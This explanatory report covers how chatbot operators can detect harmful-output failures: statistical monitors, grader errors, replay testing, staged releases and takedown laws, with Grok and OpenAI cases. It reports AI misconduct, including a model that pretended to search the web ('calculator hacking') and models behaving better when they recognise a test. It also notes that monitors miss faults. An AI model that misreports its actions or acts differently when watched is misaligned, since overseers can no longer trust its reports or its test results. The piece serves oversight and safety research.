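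The average number of views is unknown for the three million or so sexualised images that Grok posted around the start of 2026. If each got 147 views, the average for Grok's posts, the total would be about 440 million. But that average comes almost entirely from text, since only 0.1% of Grok's posts in the autumn of 2025 included an image or video. If the images averaged ten views each, the total would be 30 million.

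## How many bad answers pass before a monitor notices?

Instead of waiting for complaints, an operator can check a sample of the bot's replies with a grader, which is a person or program that judges whether each reply is harmful. The number of bad answers posted before an alarm depends mostly on how far the harmful share rises and how often the grader is wrong. Suppose the operator of the invented bot checks 1% of its 50,000 replies an hour. If the harmful share jumped from 0.1% to 1%, a perfect grader would trigger an alarm after about an hour and 500 harmful replies. If the share only doubled, to 0.2%, and the grader made ordinary mistakes, the alarm would take about 16 days, and the bot would have posted almost 39,000 harmful replies by then.

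### Why tests before release miss rare failures

The best time to find a fault is before release, by putting questions to the new version and counting the bad answers. But a clean result proves less than it seems to. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives a shortcut known as the rule of three:

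clean answers needed to rule out a rate of p, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ p

Ruling out a harmful-answer rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 test answers with no harmful ones, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million. A bot that passed all 3,000 tests could still give harmful answers almost 0.1% of the time. At 50,000 replies an hour, that would be nearly 50 harmful replies an hour.

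The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to ensure this. It takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. A grader then counts the bad answers. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the same grader found 39 hateful answers and 3.7 with forbidden self-harm content in every 100,000. At those rates, a test of 1,000 typical questions would have a 68% chance of producing no hateful answers and a 96% chance of producing none with forbidden self-harm content.

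The team also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet, and found none. From this they could rule out only kinds more common than about one in 35,000 answers, because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. Without those assumptions, the rule of three would have ruled out anything more common than one in 233,000.

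The simulations can also be badly wrong about how often a known fault will occur. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

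### Forecasting failures from near misses

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a harmless answer may have been luck. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test question, even when that probability is tiny. They then use the way the highest probabilities grow with the number of questions to predict failures that have not happened yet.

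Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between one question in 100 and one in 1,000. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, far higher than any question in the test.

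Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is precise enough to warn an operator, but not to estimate how many harmful replies a bot will post. They never forecast for more than about 1,000 times the number of questions they had tested, and they didn't study what happens when users start asking different questions.

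Estimating a tiny probability by asking a model the same question repeatedly takes many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

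The same experiments also show that asking a question only once can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. In 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An operator could test the original wording thousands of times and conclude that the topic was safe.

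All these methods apply only to the version of the bot the operator tested. Tests run without the obsolete instructions that caused Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 would not have predicted those replies. To catch a fault introduced after testing, the operator has to keep checking the bot's replies for changes.

### Adding up weak evidence

If 0.1% of the invented bot's replies are normally harmful, an operator that audits 500 replies an hour finds one harmful reply every two hours on average. If the share doubles to 0.2%, the operator finds one an hour on average. The chance of finding none in a given hour is 61% in normal times and 37% during the failure, so one hour's count is weak evidence of whether the bot is failing.

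The quality-control charts that factories adopted in the 1920s and 1930s judged each measurement or batch separately, so they were poor at finding small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements or batches instead, a method called the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The operator must specify the normal share of harmful answers, p₀, and the higher share the test should detect, p₁.

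1. Each harmful reply in the audit adds ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) to a running total, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rise from 0.1% to 1%, that is ln 10, or 2.30.
2. Each harmless reply changes the total by ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)), which here subtracts about 0.009.
3. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. Otherwise, months of normal replies would build up a huge negative balance that a failure would have to cancel before anyone noticed it.
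4. When the total reaches a chosen threshold, the alarm goes off.

In a normal hour, 500 audited replies lower the total by 3.4 on average, so it stays near zero. When a failure makes 1% of replies harmful, 500 audited replies raise the total by 7.0.

A monitor with a lower alarm threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose average shifts after the 500th, by too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the shift 60 measurements later, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

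Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade-off in 1971. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, setting the threshold at the logarithm of the tolerated time between false alarms guarantees that they are at least that far apart on average. The average delay before a real alarm is then roughly:

delay ≈ ln(tolerated time between false alarms) ÷ evidence gained per hour

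Lorden proved that when false alarms have to be very rare, no other test has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. The evidence gained per hour is the number of audited replies multiplied by the average each one adds to the total during the failure:

evidence per reply = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

### How long the invented bot would go unnoticed

Suppose the operator audits 500 replies an hour, updates its running total of evidence hourly and tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 hours. The alarm threshold for that total is ln 1,000, or 6.91. With a perfect grader, a rise in the rate of bad replies from 0.1% to 1% yields 0.01407 of evidence per reply, or 7.03 an hour, so the delay is 6.91 ÷ 7.03, about one hour. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, about a ninth as large, yields only 0.193 an hour and takes about 36 hours to detect.

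Now suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The test can count only flagged replies, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the standard formula for their share, which in this case is:

flagged share = 0.9 × harmful share + 0.01 × (1 − harmful share)

The grader normally flags 1.089% of replies. It flags 1.89% when the harmful share rises to 1%, and 1.178% when the harmful share rises to 0.2%. With the normal rate as p₀ and the higher rate as p₁, the evidence falls to 1.22 an hour for the larger rise and 0.0179 an hour for the smaller one. The delay becomes about six hours for the larger rise and about 386 hours (16 days) for the smaller one.

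Auditing every reply gives 100 times as much evidence per hour, but the operator has to update the total more often to benefit. If the operator updates it every minute, one false alarm in 1,000 hours means one in 60,000 updates, so the threshold rises to ln 60,000, or 11.0.

| Harmful share rises from 0.1% to | Grader | Delay when auditing 1% | Harmful replies by then | Delay when auditing everything | Harmful replies by then |
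|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Perfect | 1 hour | 490 | 1 minute | 8 |
| 1% | Fallible | 6 hours | 2,800 | 5 minutes | 45 |
| 0.2% | Perfect | 36 hours | 3,600 | 34 minutes | 57 |
| 0.2% | Fallible | 16 days | 39,000 | 6 hours | 610 |

The slight failure produces more harmful replies before the alarm than the severe one because it goes unnoticed for much longer. Half of the harmful replies in the slight failure's rows would have appeared anyway at the normal rate, but the other half still outnumber the replies from the severe failure.

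All these delays are first-order approximations, which are least accurate when the alarm comes after only one or two updates. With the perfect grader and a harmful share of 1%, five harmful replies in the first hour's audit trigger the alarm, and there is a 56% chance of finding at least that many. Otherwise the alarm comes at least an hour later. The average delay is therefore about 1.6 hours, not the approximate one hour.

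A bot that posts less often than the invented one would take longer to catch, but it would post the same number of harmful replies before the alarm. At Grok's average of 13,088 replies an hour, with 1% of them audited, a rise in harmful replies to 1% would take about four hours to detect with the perfect grader and 22 with the fallible one.

The example also assumes that the operator knows how bad the failure will be. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls that kind of assumption "extremely oversimplified". A test set up for a rise to 1% would be almost useless against a rise to 0.2%, because the running total would still fall by 2.2 an hour on average. A test set up for 0.2% would catch a rise to 1% in a little over two hours, so it's safer to prepare for a small rise. Xie and colleagues describe versions of the test that check for many possible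 rises at once, which takes more computing.

### Why false positives do so much damage

The fallible grader is slower than a perfect one almost entirely because of its false positives. If it missed 10% of harmful replies but never flagged a harmless one, it would detect the rise in the harmful share to 0.2% in 40 hours, only four more than a perfect grader. With false positives, it takes 16 days. In a normal hour's audit, about five of the 5.4 flagged replies are false positives, so doubling the harmful share raises the number flagged only to 5.9.

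Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the delay from 16 days to about three. Alternatively, having a person recheck the five or six replies flagged each hour would reduce it to 40 hours, if that person made no mistakes. If every reply were audited, about 545 would be flagged each hour, and rechecking them would require a team.

An experiment on a much smaller scale also suggests that the grader matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens, or word fragments, a model writes between when it starts making things up and when a detector raises the alarm. A simple detector that scored each token separately took 31 tokens, and a learned version of the cumulative-sum test took 11 to 13. But a better scoring method took 18 without adding up scores across tokens, so most of the improvement came from judging each token better.

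A small change in the false-positive rate can look like a failure. If a war or an election led users to ask about more violent subjects and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the grader would flag 1.189% of replies, more than if the harmful share had doubled. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, also points out that chatbot conversations aren't independent of each other, although the simplest version of the test assumes they are. On X, one viral thread can produce hundreds of similar requests and a burst of flags.

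Operators can estimate the true harmful share from the flagged share by running the formula backwards, a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. But when harm is rare, the estimate depends heavily on how precisely they know the grader's error rates. If the false-positive rate is really 1% and the operator believes it is 0.9%, a true harmful share of 0.1% comes out as 0.21%. To measure the false-positive rate that precisely, people would have to label almost 40,000 harmless replies by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make errors much worse when the grader is weak and the labelled examples don't match the replies it is grading. The correction also adds no new evidence, so it can't shorten the delay.

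One false alarm in every 1,000 hours means about nine a year. If the bot has two real failures a year, four alarms in five will be false, and staff may then be slow to act on a real one. Allowing only one false alarm in 10,000 hours would reduce them to about one a year but make each detection delay a third longer. That would add 20 minutes for a failure that takes an hour to detect, and more than five days for one that takes 16 days.

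### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only to harms that the grader checks for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a better way of combining its existing test results would not have revealed the problem. An open-ended audit can help. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it only afterwards, and calculator hacking was fairly common for a fault of this kind.

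An overall average can also hide a failure in one language or on one topic. Suppose 2% of the invented bot's replies are in Polish, and a fault raises the harmful share of those replies from 0.1% to 5%. The overall harmful share rises only to about 0.2%, which takes 36 hours to detect even with a perfect grader. A separate test for Polish would detect the fault in about five hours, even with only ten audited replies an hour, because the harmful share rises so much within that group.

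Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If fifty tests each gave one false alarm per 1,000 hours, together they would give one every 20 hours. To bring the total back to one per 1,000 hours, each test could give only one per 50,000 hours, and the Polish failure would then take about seven hours to detect. That is still much faster than 36 hours, but it works only if the operator has thought of the right groups to separate.

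A monitor can also ask the bot the same questions before and after an update. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts, while limiting false alarms. Since the questions stay the same, a change in what users talk about can't cause a false alarm. But a fixed set of questions can miss a fault that only unusual requests trigger.

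The most serious omission is that a grader's accuracy can fall sharply during the failure it is supposed to catch. The filter that found no identity attacks in @GrokSet was poorly suited to detecting coded antisemitism or attacks written in Polish. Many graders are language models, sometimes from the same family as the bot, and a grader trained on similar material may make some of the same mistakes. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-5 to grade its successors, though they relied on graders that OpenAI had already validated.

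*Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a language model caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present when it graded AI agents handling transactions for real customers. If the invented bot's grader caught 20% of harmful replies instead of 90%, a rise in the harmful share to 1% would take about four days to detect instead of six hours. If it caught none of them, the alarm would go off only by accident, even with every reply audited. A low number of flags could therefore mean either that the bot was behaving well or that the grader couldn't recognise what was wrong.

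People have to read some of the replies that the grader passed to find any harmful ones it missed. By the rule of three, if 1% of the passed replies were harmful, reading 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

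## Which kinds of monitoring would shorten the delay?

An operator can look for a fault before a new version goes live, before each reply appears, or after the replies are public. Early checks prevent the most exposure, but they work best on faults the operator has thought of. The strongest published evidence is for replaying old requests on a new version, because OpenAI compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Several other measures have little evidence behind them beyond operators' promises. None of these measures helps if the people who see an alarm can't or won't stop the bot.

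### Replaying old requests on a new version

Replay can eliminate the delay in detection, because the operator finds the fault before any user does. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's version could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. For that content, replay was right 92% of the time and the existing test 54%.

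OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was 1.5 times too high or too low. Assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well across the 20 categories the company tracked for GPT-5.4. But the replay forecasts beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That is encouraging for catching failures, which are large changes by definition.

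Models often recognise traditional safety tests and may behave better in them. Replaying conversations largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all traditional tests.

The invented bot receives 10,000 requests in 12 minutes. If the operator replayed those requests, the old version would give about 10 harmful replies, and a version with a 1% harmful share would give about 100. A doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is harder to detect, especially with the fallible grader from the last section. But if the operator replayed a million requests, or 20 hours of traffic, the grader would flag about 10,900 replies from the old version and 11,800 from the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Auditing 1% of live replies would take 16 days to reveal the same increase. Replaying a million requests would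 require computing time for answers that nobody will read, plus the work of building the system, which OpenAI describes as a one-time cost.

A replay has to run the whole system, including the code around the model. According to Engadget, xAI traced Grok's antisemitic replies to a code change that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Sending the same posts straight to the model would not have revealed that fault. OpenAI's tests left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so they could have missed a fault confined to either.

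Old requests are also a poor guide to how people will use a new feature. Users were already asking Grok for sexualised images in December 2025, so a replay with the "Edit Image" feature would have produced some, but it couldn't have forecast that Grok's output of images would rise 14-fold. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The company reports that replay has already informed its release decisions, but it gives no example of a release it delayed, and the method's best detection, of calculator hacking, was retrospective.

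### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it only if measurements stay normal. This may not raise the alarm any sooner, but it reduces the number of harmful replies posted before then. If 1% of the invented bot's users get the new version, it writes 500 replies an hour. Grading all 500 takes as much work as auditing 1% of everything and raises an alarm about as quickly. With the fallible grader, a rise to a 1% harmful share would take six hours to detect either way, but the bot would have posted about 28 harmful replies instead of 2,800.

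The operator can also compare the two groups of users over the same hours. If a war leads people to ask about more violent subjects, the change will appear in both groups, so the operator won't mistake it for a fault in the new version.

The travel company Airbnb has automated the process for its own software. Its system releases a change to more users in stages, measures the effects at each stage and shuts the change down immediately if any measure turns very bad. Such systems need statistics designed for repeated checking. An ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has about a 19% risk if the operator checks it ten times as the data come in. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A chatbot operator using a system like Airbnb's would also have to measure the share of outputs that are harmful.

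OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so a slower release would only have produced misleading results for longer. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks in its replays. The list includes emotional reliance but not sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for sycophancy separately.

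A more recent case involved Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In spring 2026, three separate changes made it worse at its job, though not harmful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

- A lower default setting for how hard the model reasons lasted from 4 March to 7 April.
- A bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April.
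- An instruction to write less lasted from 16 to 20 April.

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one test only after it ran a broader set. The bug had passed human and automated reviews. Anthropic's tests of the public version also missed it because an unrelated change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Releasing several changes in overlapping stages can therefore make it harder for an operator to tell which one is at fault.

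Anthropic has promised gradual releases, longer trial periods and a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Such tests matter for Grok too, since its failure in May 2025 began with an edit to its prompt. Some large online services use the same staged comparison for changes to settings and data as for new code. But the edit to Grok's prompt was unauthorised, and a rule that staff can ignore wouldn't have stopped it. The software would have to prevent anyone from changing the prompt for all users at once.

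A staged rollout might have helped most with Grok's image editing. Before the surge, Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day. If X had offered the feature to only 1% of users, Grok would have posted roughly 350. If about half of those showed people in minimal attire, as in Bouchaud's sample, anyone who looked at 20 would have seen about ten. A craze is also less likely to grow when 99% of users can't join in.

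### Checking each reply before it appears

A classifier can check every reply before the bot posts it and hold back any it classifies as harmful. When it correctly holds back a harmful reply, no one sees it, so delays in detection, response and removal no longer matter.

The drawback is that some harmless replies would be blocked too. If the invented bot used the fallible grader, which catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it would block 45 harmful replies and about 500 harmless ones in a normal hour. During a failure in which 1% of replies are harmful, it would block 450 harmful replies and 495 harmless ones an hour. It would still post 50 harmful replies an hour during the failure, about as many as it normally posts with no check.

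An operator can have the bot try again after a reply is flagged, or have a slower, more accurate model make the final decision, rather than discard every flagged reply. Few people would mind waiting a few more seconds for an answer in a public thread.

The number of blocked replies also works as an alarm. In the example, it jumps from about 545 an hour to 945, which would be obvious within minutes. An operator that blocks bad replies without counting them loses this warning, and may not notice that the harmful replies its classifier misses have also multiplied.

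A check for harmful language may not catch every strange reply. When Grok answered a question about a baseball player's salary with remarks about attacks on white farmers, the clearest sign of trouble was that it hadn't answered the question. A second check could test only whether a reply makes sense and addresses the request. It would not require any information about South African politics, and it would also catch gibberish.

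Bloomberg Government reported that during the July 2025 failure, xAI said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posts it. There are no public measurements of how well this check works. In August 2026, Grok posted a call to kill Musk, so any check in place then either didn't cover threats or missed this one.

The evidence is better for sexualised images, because researchers ran classifiers over images Grok had already posted. The model CCDH used had an F1 score of 95%. If that means it caught 95% of the sexualised images and 95% of its flags were right, X could have used it to block about 2.85 million of the three million. It would have missed about 150,000 and wrongly blocked about as many harmless ones. It would also have blocked pictures people had requested of themselves in swimwear, which X might have wanted to allow.

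### Reading a sample of what the bot has posted

Checks on live replies come too late to prevent all exposure, but they can find faults that nobody predicted. An automated grader alone can miss such faults, and people can't read enough replies to catch every fault it misses.

Software can help by summarising what people use a chatbot for. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title. Staff can scan the list of groups without reading anyone's private conversation. In late December 2025, such a list would have made a fast-growing group of requests to undress women in photographs hard to overlook, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

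Clio is probably less suited to detecting a change in the chatbot's tone, because flattering and sensible answers to the same question have the same topic. In its account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic doesn't mention Clio and credits the users who sent specific examples.

An operator with a long list of suspicious replies also has to decide which to read first. Edelson and colleagues built a model that predicts a Facebook post's future engagement and suggest that platforms could use such predictions to order their reviews. This would shorten the time to removal for the replies that add most to total exposure.

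Ordering replies by predicted reach has two drawbacks. The replies at the top of the list aren't a random sample, so the operator would still need one to estimate the share of all replies that are harmful. And an accusation against a private person in an obscure thread would come near the bottom, however dangerous it was, so the operator would also need a separate queue for replies about named individuals.

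### Counting complaints

Complaints cost the operator almost nothing to collect, and users noticed the bad answers in every failure with a known timeline. But a rise in complaints can be hard to detect. Suppose the invented bot normally gets 200 complaints an hour, and during a failure it also gives 500 harmful replies an hour, one in 20 of which leads to an extra complaint. The hourly total rises to 225, which could easily be chance. Over four hours, the total would be 900 instead of 800, which would rarely happen by chance if complaints were otherwise steady.

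In practice, the number of complaints isn't steady. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Sorting complaints by subject makes a rise easier to see. If only two of the hypothetical bot's 200 hourly complaints normally concern hateful replies, an extra 25 will stand out within the hour.

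Operators also need to monitor the places where users complain. When Grok produced gibberish in August 2026, many users complained on its Reddit forum, according to Сизов. Because starting a new session often fixed the problem, many of them may have had no reason to contact the company.

Users on X also complain by quoting and replying to posts. A monitor could list the Grok posts that draw far more quotes and replies than usual, and staff could read the top few every 15 minutes. This would catch the most visible failures quickly, but only after other users had begun spreading them. It would catch nothing in private chats and few of the bad answers that people are pleased with.

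### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can sample a public bot's replies without the operator's help, if the platform lets them. @GrokSet normally collected a batch of about 300 conversations every six hours. If 1% of Grok's replies were harmful, someone who graded one reply from each conversation as it arrived, without mistakes, would find about three harmful replies in each batch on average, with a 5% chance of finding none.

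At the normal rate of about 0.1%, a batch would contain three or more harmful conversations only about five times a year, so three is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. During the failure, the first full batch would have a 58% chance of setting off the alarm, and the first two together would have an 82% chance. In most cases, the alarm would go off after six to 12 hours, probably later than the first angry posts from users. In July 2025, when the researchers were collecting only 150 conversations per batch, two batches would have had about a 35% chance of setting it off.

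Even a slow outside sample would give an estimate of the share of replies that are harmful and preserve copies of the replies before anyone deleted them. Complaints can't provide either, and both are missing for July 2025.

The main obstacle is access to platform data. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give public data to researchers who meet certain conditions. AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to study tools for making sexual images without consent. X replied that the application didn't show a connection to the risks named in the law, wording it has used to refuse many other researchers, according to Marsh. AlgorithmWatch got no reply to a complaint in July or to later emails to staff. Apple and Google gave the group access to app store data fairly easily, but Meta attached burdensome rules, some of which make findings harder to report.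 At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for offences that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

An outsider who can't sample the bot's replies can still test it by asking questions. If 5% of Grok's replies mentioned "white genocide" during the May 2025 failure (the real share is unknown), someone asking it the same 50 harmless questions every hour would have had a 92% chance of getting at least one such reply in any given hour. Harmless questions would have worked less well in July, when Grok was matching the tone of hateful users. Adding hateful requests would have made the test better at finding the fault, but it would also have prompted Grok to publish more hateful replies.

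Asking in private avoids this, but a chatbot can fail in one place and not another. The July fault was in the code for Grok's public account. The gibberish in August 2026 appeared on Grok's website but didn't affect the public account.

Testers can also detect an unannounced change to a model by asking it the same question many times each day. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to name a colour 200 times, and it answers "blue" 30% of the time one day and 45% the next. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. The test dates the change but doesn't show whether the new version is worse. Daily results from early July 2025 might have helped to settle whether Grok's behaviour changed on the 7th, as xAI says, or some days earlier. The questions must be unrelated to the news, because Grok's answers on current events change even when the model doesn't.

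Replay also works for outsiders, who can use public conversations in place of private ones. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final answers. On average, the resulting rates of misbehaviour were within about a factor of three of the real ones. Errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with agents, which carry out tasks using other software. The researchers also gave 10,000 of the conversations to 15 models from four companies, so an outsider could use replay to compare rival chatbots.

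For Grok, the requests in @GrokSet would be a closer match than those in WildChat. But the model that outsiders reach through a developer interface doesn't have the public account's prompt or code, where xAI located the faults of May and July 2025.

### Who can switch the bot off?

Response latency includes the time staff spend deciding what to do after an alarm. If the operator of the invented bot grades every reply and the share of harmful replies rises to 1%, the fallible grader detects the rise after about five minutes and 45 harmful replies. If staff then take three hours to get permission to pause the bot, it posts another 1,500 harmful replies.

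Software could pause the bot as soon as the alarm sounds and let people decide whether to restart it. With one false alarm every 1,000 hours and an hour's pause for each, the bot would be offline for about nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. That seems a minor loss for a bot that answers questions on a social network. The same downtime would matter much more for a chatbot that people rely on at work or in a crisis, so automatically restoring the previous version would usually be better than switching it off.

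An operator can also pause only part of a chatbot. X could have switched off photo editing and left Grok's text replies running. If a fault affects one language, the operator can stop replies in that language until someone who reads it has checked the problem.

When a person has to decide, it should be someone on duty who doesn't need approval from a manager with other priorities. OpenAI's testers could report that GPT-4o felt slightly off, but they couldn't stop the release. The company's promise to let such doubts block a launch would solve this problem if the company keeps it even when the other results look good.

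Several lawsuits allege that Musk's companies had plenty of warning about Grok's images. New Mexico's complaint, filed on 1 December 2026, alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned them that Grok was prone to producing sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented. The state's press release doesn't date the warnings, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* says the court in former xAI engineer Devin Kim's case may have to decide whether his warnings were legally protected or part of an ordinary workplace dispute.

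Virginia goes further and argues that weak safeguards were part of the business plan, "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has ruled on these claims, but five days did pass between X's first official statement about the images and its first restriction. An earlier alarm wouldn't necessarily have shortened that delay.

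### Which measures would have caught the recorded failures?

Nobody has rerun these failures with better monitoring in place, so the table gives inferences from what is known about each fault.

| Failure | Most promising measure | Earliest likely catch | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Blocking abusive replies before posting | Before the first openly abusive post | The weaker language classifiers of 2016 |
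| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Replay or a small trial, with a test for sycophancy | Before the release on 24 April | OpenAI had no such test |
| Grok, May 2025 | Checking that each reply addresses the request | Within minutes of the first bad replies | Nobody with authority on duty at 3.15 a.m. |
| Grok, July 2025 | Replay through the whole system, or a staged release | Before 11 p.m. on 7 July with replay; within hours with staging | Coded antisemitism, or languages the grader couldn't read |
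| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | A staged release, or blocking images before posting | December, before the surge | An operator unwilling to restrict the feature |
| Grok's threats and accusations, August 2026 | Blocking threats before posting | Before the first threat appeared | Accusations that sound like ordinary news |
| Grok gibberish, August 2026 | Checking that each answer makes sense | With the first bad answers | A check that ran only on the public account |

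Replaying earlier conversations would have been little use for Tay, which had had none with the American public, or in May 2025, when somebody changed Grok's prompt without permission. For Grok, the most useful single addition would probably be a check before posting, because it works however the fault got in. The check should cover both harm and relevance, with an automatic pause when the number of blocked replies jumps. It might still have let through much of the coded antisemitism of July 2025, and it would have done little about ChatGPT's flattery, because each answer looked acceptable when read alone.

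## Do legal deadlines shorten the delay?

Legal deadlines can shorten the time a harmful post stays online after someone reports it, but they start only with the report, and many people may have seen the post by then. Other laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within days or weeks, but a failure like Grok's in July 2025 would already be over by then. A duty to assess a feature's risks before launch could prevent a failure. X had that duty in the European Union and Britain when Grok began posting sexualised images, but by the autumn of 2026 neither regulator had published a finding on whether X had met it.

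### How long platforms have to remove a post

The EU's shortest deadline is for terrorist content. Since June 2022, companies that host users' posts have had one hour to remove such content after a national authority orders it. For other illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline, but a host that learns of an illegal post must act "expeditiously" or lose its protection from liability for that post. Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't set a fixed deadline either. Platforms must have systems designed to minimise how long the most serious illegal content stays up, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page from Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

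In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent after the person shown makes a valid request. Platforms must also remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, began enforcing these requirements on 19 May 2026, after sending reminders to X and 14 other companies the week before (FTC, 2026).

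India cut its deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three (Hindustan Times, *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms*, 2026). The three hours start from a government notice or a court order (News On AIR, *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms*, 2026). The limit is two hours for intimate images published without consent (Aryan, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*, 2026).

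The table shows the estimated effect of each deadline if the platform used all the time allowed. The percentages come from the illustrative curve for human tweets, so they are only a rough guide to a chatbot's posts.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | First-day views prevented if notice comes at once | First-day views prevented if notice comes after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
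| EU, terrorist content | An authority's order | 1 hour | 55% | 22% |
| India, intimate images | A complaint by or for the person shown | 2 hours | 43% | 19% |
| India, other unlawful content | A government notice or court order | 3 hours | 36% | 17% |
| US, intimate images | A valid request by or for the person shown | 48 hours | None | None |

If the notice comes after six hours, cutting the deadline from three hours to one would raise the share prevented from 17% to 22%. Keeping the three-hour deadline but getting the notice after one hour would raise it to 31%. Most of the delay on large platforms comes before anyone notifies them, so stricter deadlines can shorten only the smaller part of it.

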